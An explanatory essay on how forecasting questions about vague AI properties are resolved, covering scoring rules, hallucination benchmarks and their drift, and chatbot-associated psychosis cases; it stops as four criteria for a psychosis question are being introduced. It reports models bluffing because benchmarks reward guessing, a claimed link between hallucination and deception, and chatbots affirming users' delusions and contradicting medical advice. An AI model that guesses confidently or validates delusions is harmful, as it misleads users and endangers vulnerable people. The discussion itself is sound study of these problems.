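# How forecasts about vaguely defined AI properties are resolved

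## How a forecasting question is written, settled and scored

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability and that someone later settles by checking what happened. The US Weather Bureau was scoring rain forecasts this way by 1950. Between 2011 and 2013, the US intelligence community ran a tournament of more than 200 questions, on topics from the price of oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). People now ask the same kind of question about AI, such as whether models will stop hallucinating (presenting false or invented statements as fact), whether chatbots will cause psychosis, and whether some system will become generally intelligent or deceive the company that built it.

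A forecast about the price of oil can be settled by checking the published price, but "hallucinating" and "generally intelligent" have no agreed meaning. Somebody still has to decide the result of a question that uses these terms, and that decision is called the question's resolution. The resolution criteria are the written rules for making the decision, and the resolver is the person, platform, panel or computer program that applies them.

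Forecasting questions use numbers and written rules to stop forecasters from explaining away their misses. Tetlock and colleagues note that when a pundit says something "might happen", listeners can take it to mean a 10% or a 90% chance depending on context, and the pundit can later claim that it nearly happened or will still happen. A stated probability removes the ambiguity about how likely the pundit thought the event was, but only good resolution criteria rule out the later excuses.

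### From title to result

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people submit probabilities and build a track record. Its question *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) is about as simple as AI questions get. OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT, and GPT-5 was the expected successor to its GPT-4 model.

An author drafts the title, some background and the criteria, but only the criteria count at resolution. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask authors to define their terms, name an authoritative source, decide edge cases in advance and say what happens if the source disappears. Even a plain title needs this, because readers may disagree about whether a chief executive's hint in an interview counts as announcing, or whether the expected model counts if the company ships it under another name. Volunteer moderators review the draft, and the platform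 normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Moderators also check that the title's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria, since many people will read only the title.

The GPT-5 question opened on 27 February 2025. Once a question is open, Metaculus strongly discourages edits, because people have already forecast on the old text. The question drew 393 forecasters, who could revise their forecasts until the closing date, which the author had set for 29 November. OpenAI released the model in early August, and the question resolved Yes on 8 August with the combined forecast at 99.9%. When the answer is known before the closing date, Metaculus can move that date to an earlier time when the outcome was still uncertain, and forecasters keep only the points they had earned by then. There was little to argue about in this case, because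 OpenAI chooses the names of its models and publishes them.

Other questions end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are too uncertain, for instance because reports conflict, and as "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. In both cases the question closes and nobody gets a score. *Frontier open source AI*, a series by three Metaculus users, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), repeats one question for several successive years. The question for 2024 resolved No, the one for 2025 resolved Yes, and Metaculus annulled the one for 2026. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the platform's historical rate of such closures at about 8%.

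Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, which explains why it would rather annul an ambiguous question than guess how to resolve it. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret the text differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also suffers, because it averages answers to two different questions.

Criteria drift is a change in what a question measures between its opening and its resolution, caused by an edit, a clarification or a change in a source it relies on. Metaculus permits some of this. Its administrators may clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens or where the text contradicts itself. If a source becomes defunct or inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the criteria forbid it. These policies are sensible, and the alternative is often annulment, but someone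 who forecasts before a change and doesn't return to the question may be scored under rules they have not read.

### Markets, platforms and surveys

The odds that news reports quote for AI developments come from at least three different sources, which the reports tend not to distinguish.

In a prediction market, people trade shares that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025, *SoK*). A share price of 70 cents therefore implies a probability of about 70%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 80% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. They can also sell their shares before the event is settled. Kalshi is a centralized exchange where a central arbiter decides the outcome. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and relies on an outside service, UMA, whose participants vote on the outcome only if someone disputes it.

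A forecasting question can be badly written even when a lot of money is traded on it. In October 2024 Polymarket opened a market on whom an HBO documentary would name as the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, with 15 candidates and an "other/multiple" option. Traders exchanged $44 million on it. The film named Peter Todd, who was not among the original 15, and Rahman and colleagues stress how important it is for a market to include an "other" option.

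A forecasting platform such as Metaculus asks people for their probabilities directly and combines them. The Metaculus "community prediction" is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the site's example, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although the other two forecasts are unchanged. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve public questions, except for a few important ones that Metaculus assigns to a named person or panel, called a Resolution Council.

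A survey usually asks a chosen group once and reports the median answer. It has no market price, respondents don't update their answers, and usually nobody has agreed to judge those answers later. If someone does score them, it is generally a researcher, who must then decide what the questions meant. Tetlock did this with about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts in a study published in 2005. He had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

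Programs increasingly resolve forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had three copies of an AI agent research each of 1,499 questions and used a different model whenever the three disagreed. A human expert then resolved a random hundred of the questions, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors, of which two were wrong answers and two were questions the program should have annulled. The researchers estimate from this sample that the error rate is 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

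That is a good result, but it comes from questions that had already passed a strict filter for ambiguity, which few questions about AI psychosis would pass. The three copies, all running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would not have annulled any questions on their own; every annulment came from the tie-breaking model. By contrast, *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems discover information, instructed its AI resolver to give no answer if the criteria were ambiguous or the evidence indirect.

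### What one ruling costs

The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score. Write *f* for the forecast, as a number between 0 and 1, and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Then

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the question resolves YES, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it resolves NO. Someone who shrugs and says 50% gets 0.25 either way. Over many questions one takes the average.

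The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and the same 70% forecast would score 0.18 if the event happened and 0.98 if it didn't. The usual form today counts only one of the two errors, which halves every score.

Brier's worry was that forecasters "play the system", that is, study the scoring rule instead of the sky. His rule leaves them nothing to gain by it. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *f*. Her expected score is

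*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when her forecast *f* equals *p*, the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and forecasts 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she forecasts 100% instead, it rises to 0.30, which is worse. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe under some other rules, including the logarithmic score, on which Metaculus bases its rankings.

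But *o* stands for the resolver's ruling, which on a vague question can differ from what happened. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an event will happen and thinks there is a 70% chance that the resolver will count it if it does. Her best forecast is then 63%, which will mislead anyone who reads it as her probability that the event will happen.

A disputed resolution can also affect how forecasters compare. If the resolver could reasonably have ruled either way, the score of a forecaster who said 70% differs by 0.40 depending on the ruling. The score of a rival who said 30% moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a reversal shifts their scores by 0.80 relative to each other, or 0.008 when averaged over a hundred questions. Bosse and colleagues found a gap of 0.015 between the average scores of two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149). Two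 such reversals in a hundred questions would be enough to produce a gap of that size. In a market, the ruling determines whether a trader who bought YES at 70 cents makes 30 cents or loses the 70.

### The clairvoyance test

The "clarity test" is a quick way to check whether a question is likely to cause this sort of trouble. The test is whether a clairvoyant who knows every future fact and every measurable quantity, but has no judgment of her own, could answer the question without first asking what it means. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set it out in 1988 in *Decision Analysis*, writing that it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". Forecasters often credit it to Tetlock and call it the clairvoyance test.

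Even a clairvoyant who knew every sentence that every model will ever produce could not answer "Will AI stop hallucinating?", because the question leaves its terms undefined. The person asking has to specify which models it covers, whether they may look things up on the web, and the deadline. That person also has to decide whether a wrong date counts the same as an invented court case, whether an error counts if the model said it was unsure, and whether "stop" means never again or making errors less often than a careful person does.

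Metaculus gives an example of an AI question that is hard to settle: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Questions in ordinary words can be ambiguous too. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that in "Will Waymo expand to London?", the robotaxi company's expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, with months between them.

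Suppose the hallucination question is rewritten as "Will any model show an error rate below 1% on a certain published test by 31 December 2027, according to the test's own website?" The clairvoyant could answer this at once, but the answer covers only one test, and someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question needs to know more than that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. They recommend a portfolio that includes some questions that anyone can settle but that may not matter much, and others that clearly matter but are hard to settle. Metaculus suggests breaking a broad question into several small ones, so that "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes questions about GDP rankings, reserve currencies and public debt.

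### Three ways to pin down a loose concept

Replacing a loose concept with something that can be checked is called operationalization. For AI questions it nearly always takes one of three forms.

The most popular way to resolve a forecast about a vaguely defined property is to use a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for the property. For example, Metaculus has asked whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, before 2026. An AI can satisfy the proxy without having the property, because developers may train their models towards the test and a model may do well on it but badly everywhere else.

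Another approach is to resolve the question by what a named party reports. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* depended on whether OpenAI would report a "High" score for one of its systems on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The resolver needs no technical judgment, and the clairvoyant could answer the question. But the reporting party often has a stake in the answer, and it decides what to publish, when, and in what words.

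The remaining option is to let a judge decide. The parties may plan for one, as with Metaculus's Resolution Councils, or find out later that they need one. A bet made in 2016 asked whether a restaurant would "regularly sell" cultured meat. According to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was still unclear near the end of 2021 what would count as regularly, as selling or even as a restaurant, so an arbiter had to define the terms after the fact. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends doing this deliberately. Instead of writing all the details into the rules at the start, question writers can state principles and leave the details to a later procedure. That makes sense for a concept that nobody can yet define well, but forecasters must then predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen.

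## Whether AI still hallucinates: one word, several measurements

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) published about 30 forecasting questions for anyone to answer. One question is whether leading AI systems will still regularly hallucinate in 2027 and 2030. Participants answer half of the questions with a probability and the other half with a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their answers and tell them how accurate they had been so far.

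Carlini therefore both wrote the questionnaire and judges the answers. In March 2025 he mentioned in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) that he would join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the following week, so he will partly be judging his employer's products. This is a case of self-report resolution, in which an interested party decides the outcome, but a mild one, because no money is staked on the answers and participants can try the models themselves.

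Carlini wanted people to make claims that could turn out to be wrong, and complained that confident people prefer statements like "AIs can never reason" to statements about a particular game or exam. In a 2023 dispute over hallucination, both sides made similarly vague claims. The linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press that hallucination "isn't fixable" (Matt O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two, and that people would no longer be talking about it.

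Altman's forecast that people would no longer be talking about hallucination two years later failed, because OpenAI's own researchers, among others, still were. His forecast that the problem would be "much, much better" is hard to score because he never said how much better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) states that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But Bender had already allowed that models might be right more often and still fail in obscure cases, so both can claim to have been right.

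### What counts as hallucinating

The clearest term in Carlini's question is "AI system". He uses it for anything that works without human input, and explicitly includes language models that can search the internet, run programs or use a calculator. A resolver should therefore let the model look things up. Many hallucination tests don't allow this, and a model that invents a birthday when it can't search may well find the right one online.

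Search doesn't eliminate hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a search can find no answer, and the model must then guess or admit that it doesn't know. Other errors don't come from missing information. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

It isn't obvious whether a miscount like this is a hallucination or a plain mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which would include it. Researchers often call an error "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or the outside world, and the paper classifies the wrong number of Ds as an intrinsic hallucination. Another common definition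 covers any output that the training data or the prompt doesn't support.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes the information-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield's complaint that the term has become "nearly worthless" because people now apply it to any error. It first described a strange, mostly unhuman habit of making things up. Under Caulfield's narrower meaning, AI could stop hallucinating and still make ordinary errors. Omissions fall outside all of these definitions because they are not false statements. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes a Yale study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted, an omission that could harm a patient.

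The resolver must also decide which prompts are fair. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The request was reasonable, but few users would make it. If trick prompts count, a determined tester can probably get a false answer from any model, and the answer to Carlini's question is almost certain to be YES. Excluding trick prompts requires a definition of an ordinary prompt.

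Whether a model hallucinates "regularly" depends on whose experience the resolver has in mind. If a model gives a false answer once in a thousand, someone who asks it 20 questions a day will get one about every 50 days, which few people would call regular. At the same rate, a company whose model answers ten million questions a day will produce about ten thousand false answers daily.

These choices may not matter much for 2027, because the answer is YES on most readings. Axios reports that a book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a reporter covering AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up. The choice of reading could easily decide the result for 2030.

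### What three well-known tests measure

Question writers who want to avoid this judgment will look for a published number. Three tests come up often, and they measure different things.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each of the model's replies correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often quote only the accuracy, the share of all questions the model got right, although Kalai and colleagues say SimpleQA wasn't intended for that use. Accuracy can hide a great deal of hallucination. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

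Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that tests summaries. It gives each model an article and tells it to summarize using only what the article contains. A second model, HHEM, scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of summaries counted as hallucinations.

Vectara's test measures whether a model sticks to a text, not whether it knows things. A summary breaks Vectara's instructions if it adds a true fact from outside the article, but not if it repeats the article's own mistake. A summary with one invented detail counts the same as a summary with ten. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate "answer rate", so readers can see whether a model has kept its hallucination rate low by skipping the difficult articles.

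*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and repairs or discards the ambiguous ones, much as a moderator on a forecasting platform would. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

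The model has no search or other tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, since declining is better than being wrong. One of Google's Gemini models grades the replies. Jackson and colleagues chose it because, of the four models they tried, its grades agreed most closely with human graders'. The correct answer to one question, about the energy content of coal coke, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

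Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for questions the model declined. Artificial Analysis then calculates

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, so it measures the model's tendency to guess when it lacks the answer. Jackson and colleagues also publish an "Omniscience Index", which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and runs from −100 to 100.

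None of the three tests samples the questions people actually ask. Jackson and colleagues deliberately kept questions that were hard for the leading models, which helps distinguish the models but means the rates don't measure a user's chance of getting a false answer in everyday use.

### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose two models take the same 100 questions, and no answer is partly correct. Model A knows more than Model B and rarely declines to answer, while Model B declines more than half the time.

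| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Declined | 8 | 54 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 13% | 13% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 10% |

People could reasonably call any of the three percentages a hallucination rate. False answers as a share of all questions measure how often users will get one, and Model B's share is half of Model A's. False answers as a share of attempts measure how far users can trust an answer they get, and the models are equal. Artificial Analysis uses false answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, and by that measure Model A's rate is six times Model B's.

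A forecasting question on whether Model A's hallucination rate will be below 15% would resolve YES if the rate is a share of all questions or of attempts, and NO if it is a share of the questions not answered correctly. Model B's rate is below 15% by all three measures, so a question about "any leading model" would resolve YES whichever measure the resolver used, but one about "every leading model" would again depend on the measure used for Model A.

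Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the eight questions it had declined, it would have 88 right, 12 wrong and none declined. It would make no new errors, but its rate would rise from 60% to 100%, because every question it didn't get right would be one it answered wrongly. The same change would improve its Omniscience Index from 68 to 76, so one of the company's two headline measures can get better while the other gets worse.

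Real models show the same pattern. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong, so the two models' answers were about equally unreliable even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's.

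Neither model would have met a 15% threshold on Artificial Analysis's rate, and two others that Jackson and colleagues discuss would also have missed it. xAI's Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly, the same as GPT-5, and had a rate of 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and had the highest Omniscience Index, 4.8, which implies a rate of about 49%.

All four figures are percentages of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, a qualification that news reports can easily leave out. GPT-5 got 39% of this test's questions right, so its 81% rate means about 49 wrong answers in every hundred questions, and it would be false to say that it "hallucinates 81% of the time." On an easier test where it got 80% right, the same rate would mean about 16 wrong answers.

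### When the leaderboard changes

A question writer who has picked a test and a denominator still depends on the test staying the same, but Vectara has replaced the model that evaluates summaries for its leaderboard several times. In April 2024 it announced HHEM-2.0 as an improvement on HHEM-1.0. It later moved the leaderboard to HHEM-2.1, which detects hallucinations better than GPT-4 does, according to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*. DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party guide, lists HHEM-2.3 as the current version. A better detector can judge the same summary differently from the old one, so a model's hallucination rate may change even though the model hasn't.

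In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles too, because the best models' scores on the old leaderboard had become hard to tell apart. It went from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, including much longer and more technical ones, and rewrote the prompt. It reported that the new rates were "much higher than before", as it had expected. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

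On the old leaderboard those would have been poor results. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reported that the company's small Neural Chat model had taken first place with 2.8%, just ahead of GPT-4 at 3%. A question asking whether the top model on Vectara's leaderboard would have a rate below 3% on a given date would have resolved YES when Neural Chat led and NO after the relaunch. A reader who saw only the two resolutions would conclude that AI had started to hallucinate more.

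Nobody is at fault for this criteria drift. Vectara had good reasons for the change and announced it openly. Metaculus would look for a functional equivalent of the old leaderboard, but the new one is only loosely equivalent. It still measures unsupported statements in summaries, but a 3% threshold is now much stricter.

Naming the version in the criteria would help a little. The question writer could specify the dataset, the prompt and the detector, and say what happens if Vectara retires any of them. But the articles in the dataset are private, which prevents developers from training their models on them and outsiders from running the old test on a new model. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* says the leaderboard uses the company's commercial detector, not the open version available for download. Once Vectara stops publishing the old figures, a question that requires them will probably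 be annulled.

AA-Omniscience could drift in the same way. Jackson and colleagues cite the ability to keep updating its questions with recent material as an advantage. Updates do keep the test useful for people choosing a model today, but a forecaster predicting a 2030 score needs the test to stay the same.

### Why models guess

How fast any of these rates will fall depends partly on why models make things up. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, gave a two-part explanation in their 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026.

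The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with a task that looks easier, which is to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and plausible errors into the two kinds. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

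error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small too. This leaves roughly twice the sorting error. A model that can't distinguish a stranger's true birthday from the false ones will therefore generate false ones, even if its training data contained no mistakes.

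For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers expect an error rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

The result applies only to a model fresh from pretraining, so it does not prove Bender's point. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. That system would also meet Carlini's definition of an AI system, and it fails to settle his question only because he specified a "leading" one.

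The second part explains why later training hasn't removed the habit. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns *q* points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they end up favoring the version that bluffs. Brier had the same worry about weather forecasters.

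Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", and doing this in the benchmarks that developers already care about. They doubt that another specialized hallucination test would help, because developers can ignore it. Jackson and colleagues cite this argument and penalize wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, but AA-Omniscience is itself a specialized test.

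For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a check in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the check cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried.

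The benefit at zero penalty comes from a different technique. Declining made no sense when the stated penalty was zero, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The experiment is more convincing on overconfidence. The prompt stated the penalty for an error, yet without the check all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question.

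The prompt also affects the score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. A forecasting question that names a test but not the prompt leaves room for a difference of that size.

Other writers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and argued about how much it adds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new, and calls the industry's progress since ChatGPT only moderate. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* goes further than OpenAI's researchers, arguing that models guess because training rewarded guessing, and that their internal activity while hallucinating resembles their activity during deception. If so, a model often has some signal that it is guessing, and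 better incentives could teach it to act on that signal.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and declined ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess". One might also object that OpenAI is already free to penalize guessing when it trains its own models. They reply that a model that declines more often gets worse public scores, which discourages developers from penalizing guesses.

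If developers follow the advice, hallucination rates could fall quickly even if the models answer no more questions correctly than before. In the SimpleQA experiment, the published scores imply that GPT-5 got about 44% of all questions wrong without the check and about 14% with it. Under a 15% threshold, GPT-5 would count as still hallucinating without the check but not with it. But the check also reduced the share of questions GPT-5 answered from 93% to 56%, and the share it answered correctly from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 and the check run together without human input, so the combination counts as an AI system by Carlini's definition. A question writer who doesn't want to reward a system for making fewer errors by answering fewer questions can require it to answer some minimum share of them. Vectara's chart of its top 25 models has a similar requirement, including only those that summarized at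 least 95% of the articles.

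## Whether chatbots cause psychosis: diagnosis, counting and cause

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. People with psychosis may have delusions, which are false beliefs they hold whatever the evidence, or hallucinations, such as hearing voices when nobody is speaking. Their thinking and speech may also become disorganized. Psychosis is a set of symptoms, and schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, drugs and some physical illnesses can all produce it. The 2026 review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* distinguishes patients' hallucinations from the false statements by AI that are also called hallucinations.

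Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone talks to a chatbot at great length and develops delusions, such as believing they are a prophet or have made a great scientific discovery. Lehrer writes in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* that the phrase came into use in 2025 and that nobody knows who coined it. People now also use it half-jokingly for any unhealthy relationship with AI, including letting a chatbot think for them.

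To decide whether a model has hallucinated, a resolver needs only its answer and the truth. To decide whether a chatbot caused someone's psychosis, a resolver also has to judge whether that person, given their medical history, would have become ill anyway. Even a clairvoyant who knew every future fact might be unable to tell, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

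### Why some clinicians write "AI-associated"

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because they don't know how the illness and chatbot use are connected. One of them, Karthik Sarma, told López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a sign that someone is already falling ill. It could also cause psychosis in a person who would otherwise never have had it, as some drugs can. Or it could make the illness start sooner or be more severe in people who would have become ill anyway.

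Anyone writing a question about whether chatbots "cause" psychosis should therefore state whether it counts if a chatbot brought the illness on earlier or made it worse. The terms used in the medical literature don't settle this. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use "AI psychosis" for both "induced" and "associated" psychosis in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe their cases as "delusion amplification", which suggests that the chatbot strengthened an idea the person already had.

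Headlines tend to make stronger claims than the doctors quoted in the articles. Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025) quotes the UCSF psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who had treated twelve patients hospitalized with what the article calls AI-induced psychosis. Sakata says the technology "might not introduce the delusion" but accepts it as true and reflects it back. The article adds that psychiatrists are wary of declaring outright that chatbots cause psychosis.

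### A woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first detailed case reports. The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they work. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but she had never been psychotic or manic.

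After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other things, she wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot told her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and reassured her that "you're not crazy".

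Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third drug, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis".

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She started using ChatGPT again, naming it Alfred after Batman's butler. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling by plane, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to the hospital, took cariprazine again and went home three days later without persistent delusions.

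She had used the chatbot before both episodes, but she had also lost sleep and taken the stimulant, and before the relapse she had stopped taking her antipsychotic. Nobody can separate these influences in a single patient. The relapse is some evidence against the chatbot as the main cause, because the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

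The chat logs are the best evidence that the chatbot contributed to her psychosis. Pierre and colleagues read them and concluded that the chatbot had helped her delusions form, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might for a patient who thinks the newsreader is addressing her. I see no reason to doubt this, but it concerns the content of her beliefs. Sleep loss and a stimulant could have made her psychotic, with the chatbot determining what her delusions were about. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the paper, told Live Science that the chatbot probably wasn't the only cause.

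A newspaper could also use the term "AI psychosis" for three other cases, though the illnesses began in different ways. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he started spending most evenings with an AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had a drug-induced episode, during which a chatbot endorsed his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her thousands of messages went back three months, but when her parents brought her to the hospital she also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

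### Four possible criteria

A search in December 2026 found no question on AI psychosis with publicly readable criteria on a forecasting platform's own site. The nearest was a Metaculus question by MaxR (2021) about romantic AI companions. Forecasters' combined estimate was 5.84 million, and Metaculus closed the question as ambiguous in February 2025. The four criteria below therefore illustrate how someone might write a question on AI psychosis. People fear that chatbots make some users psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an existing illness worse.

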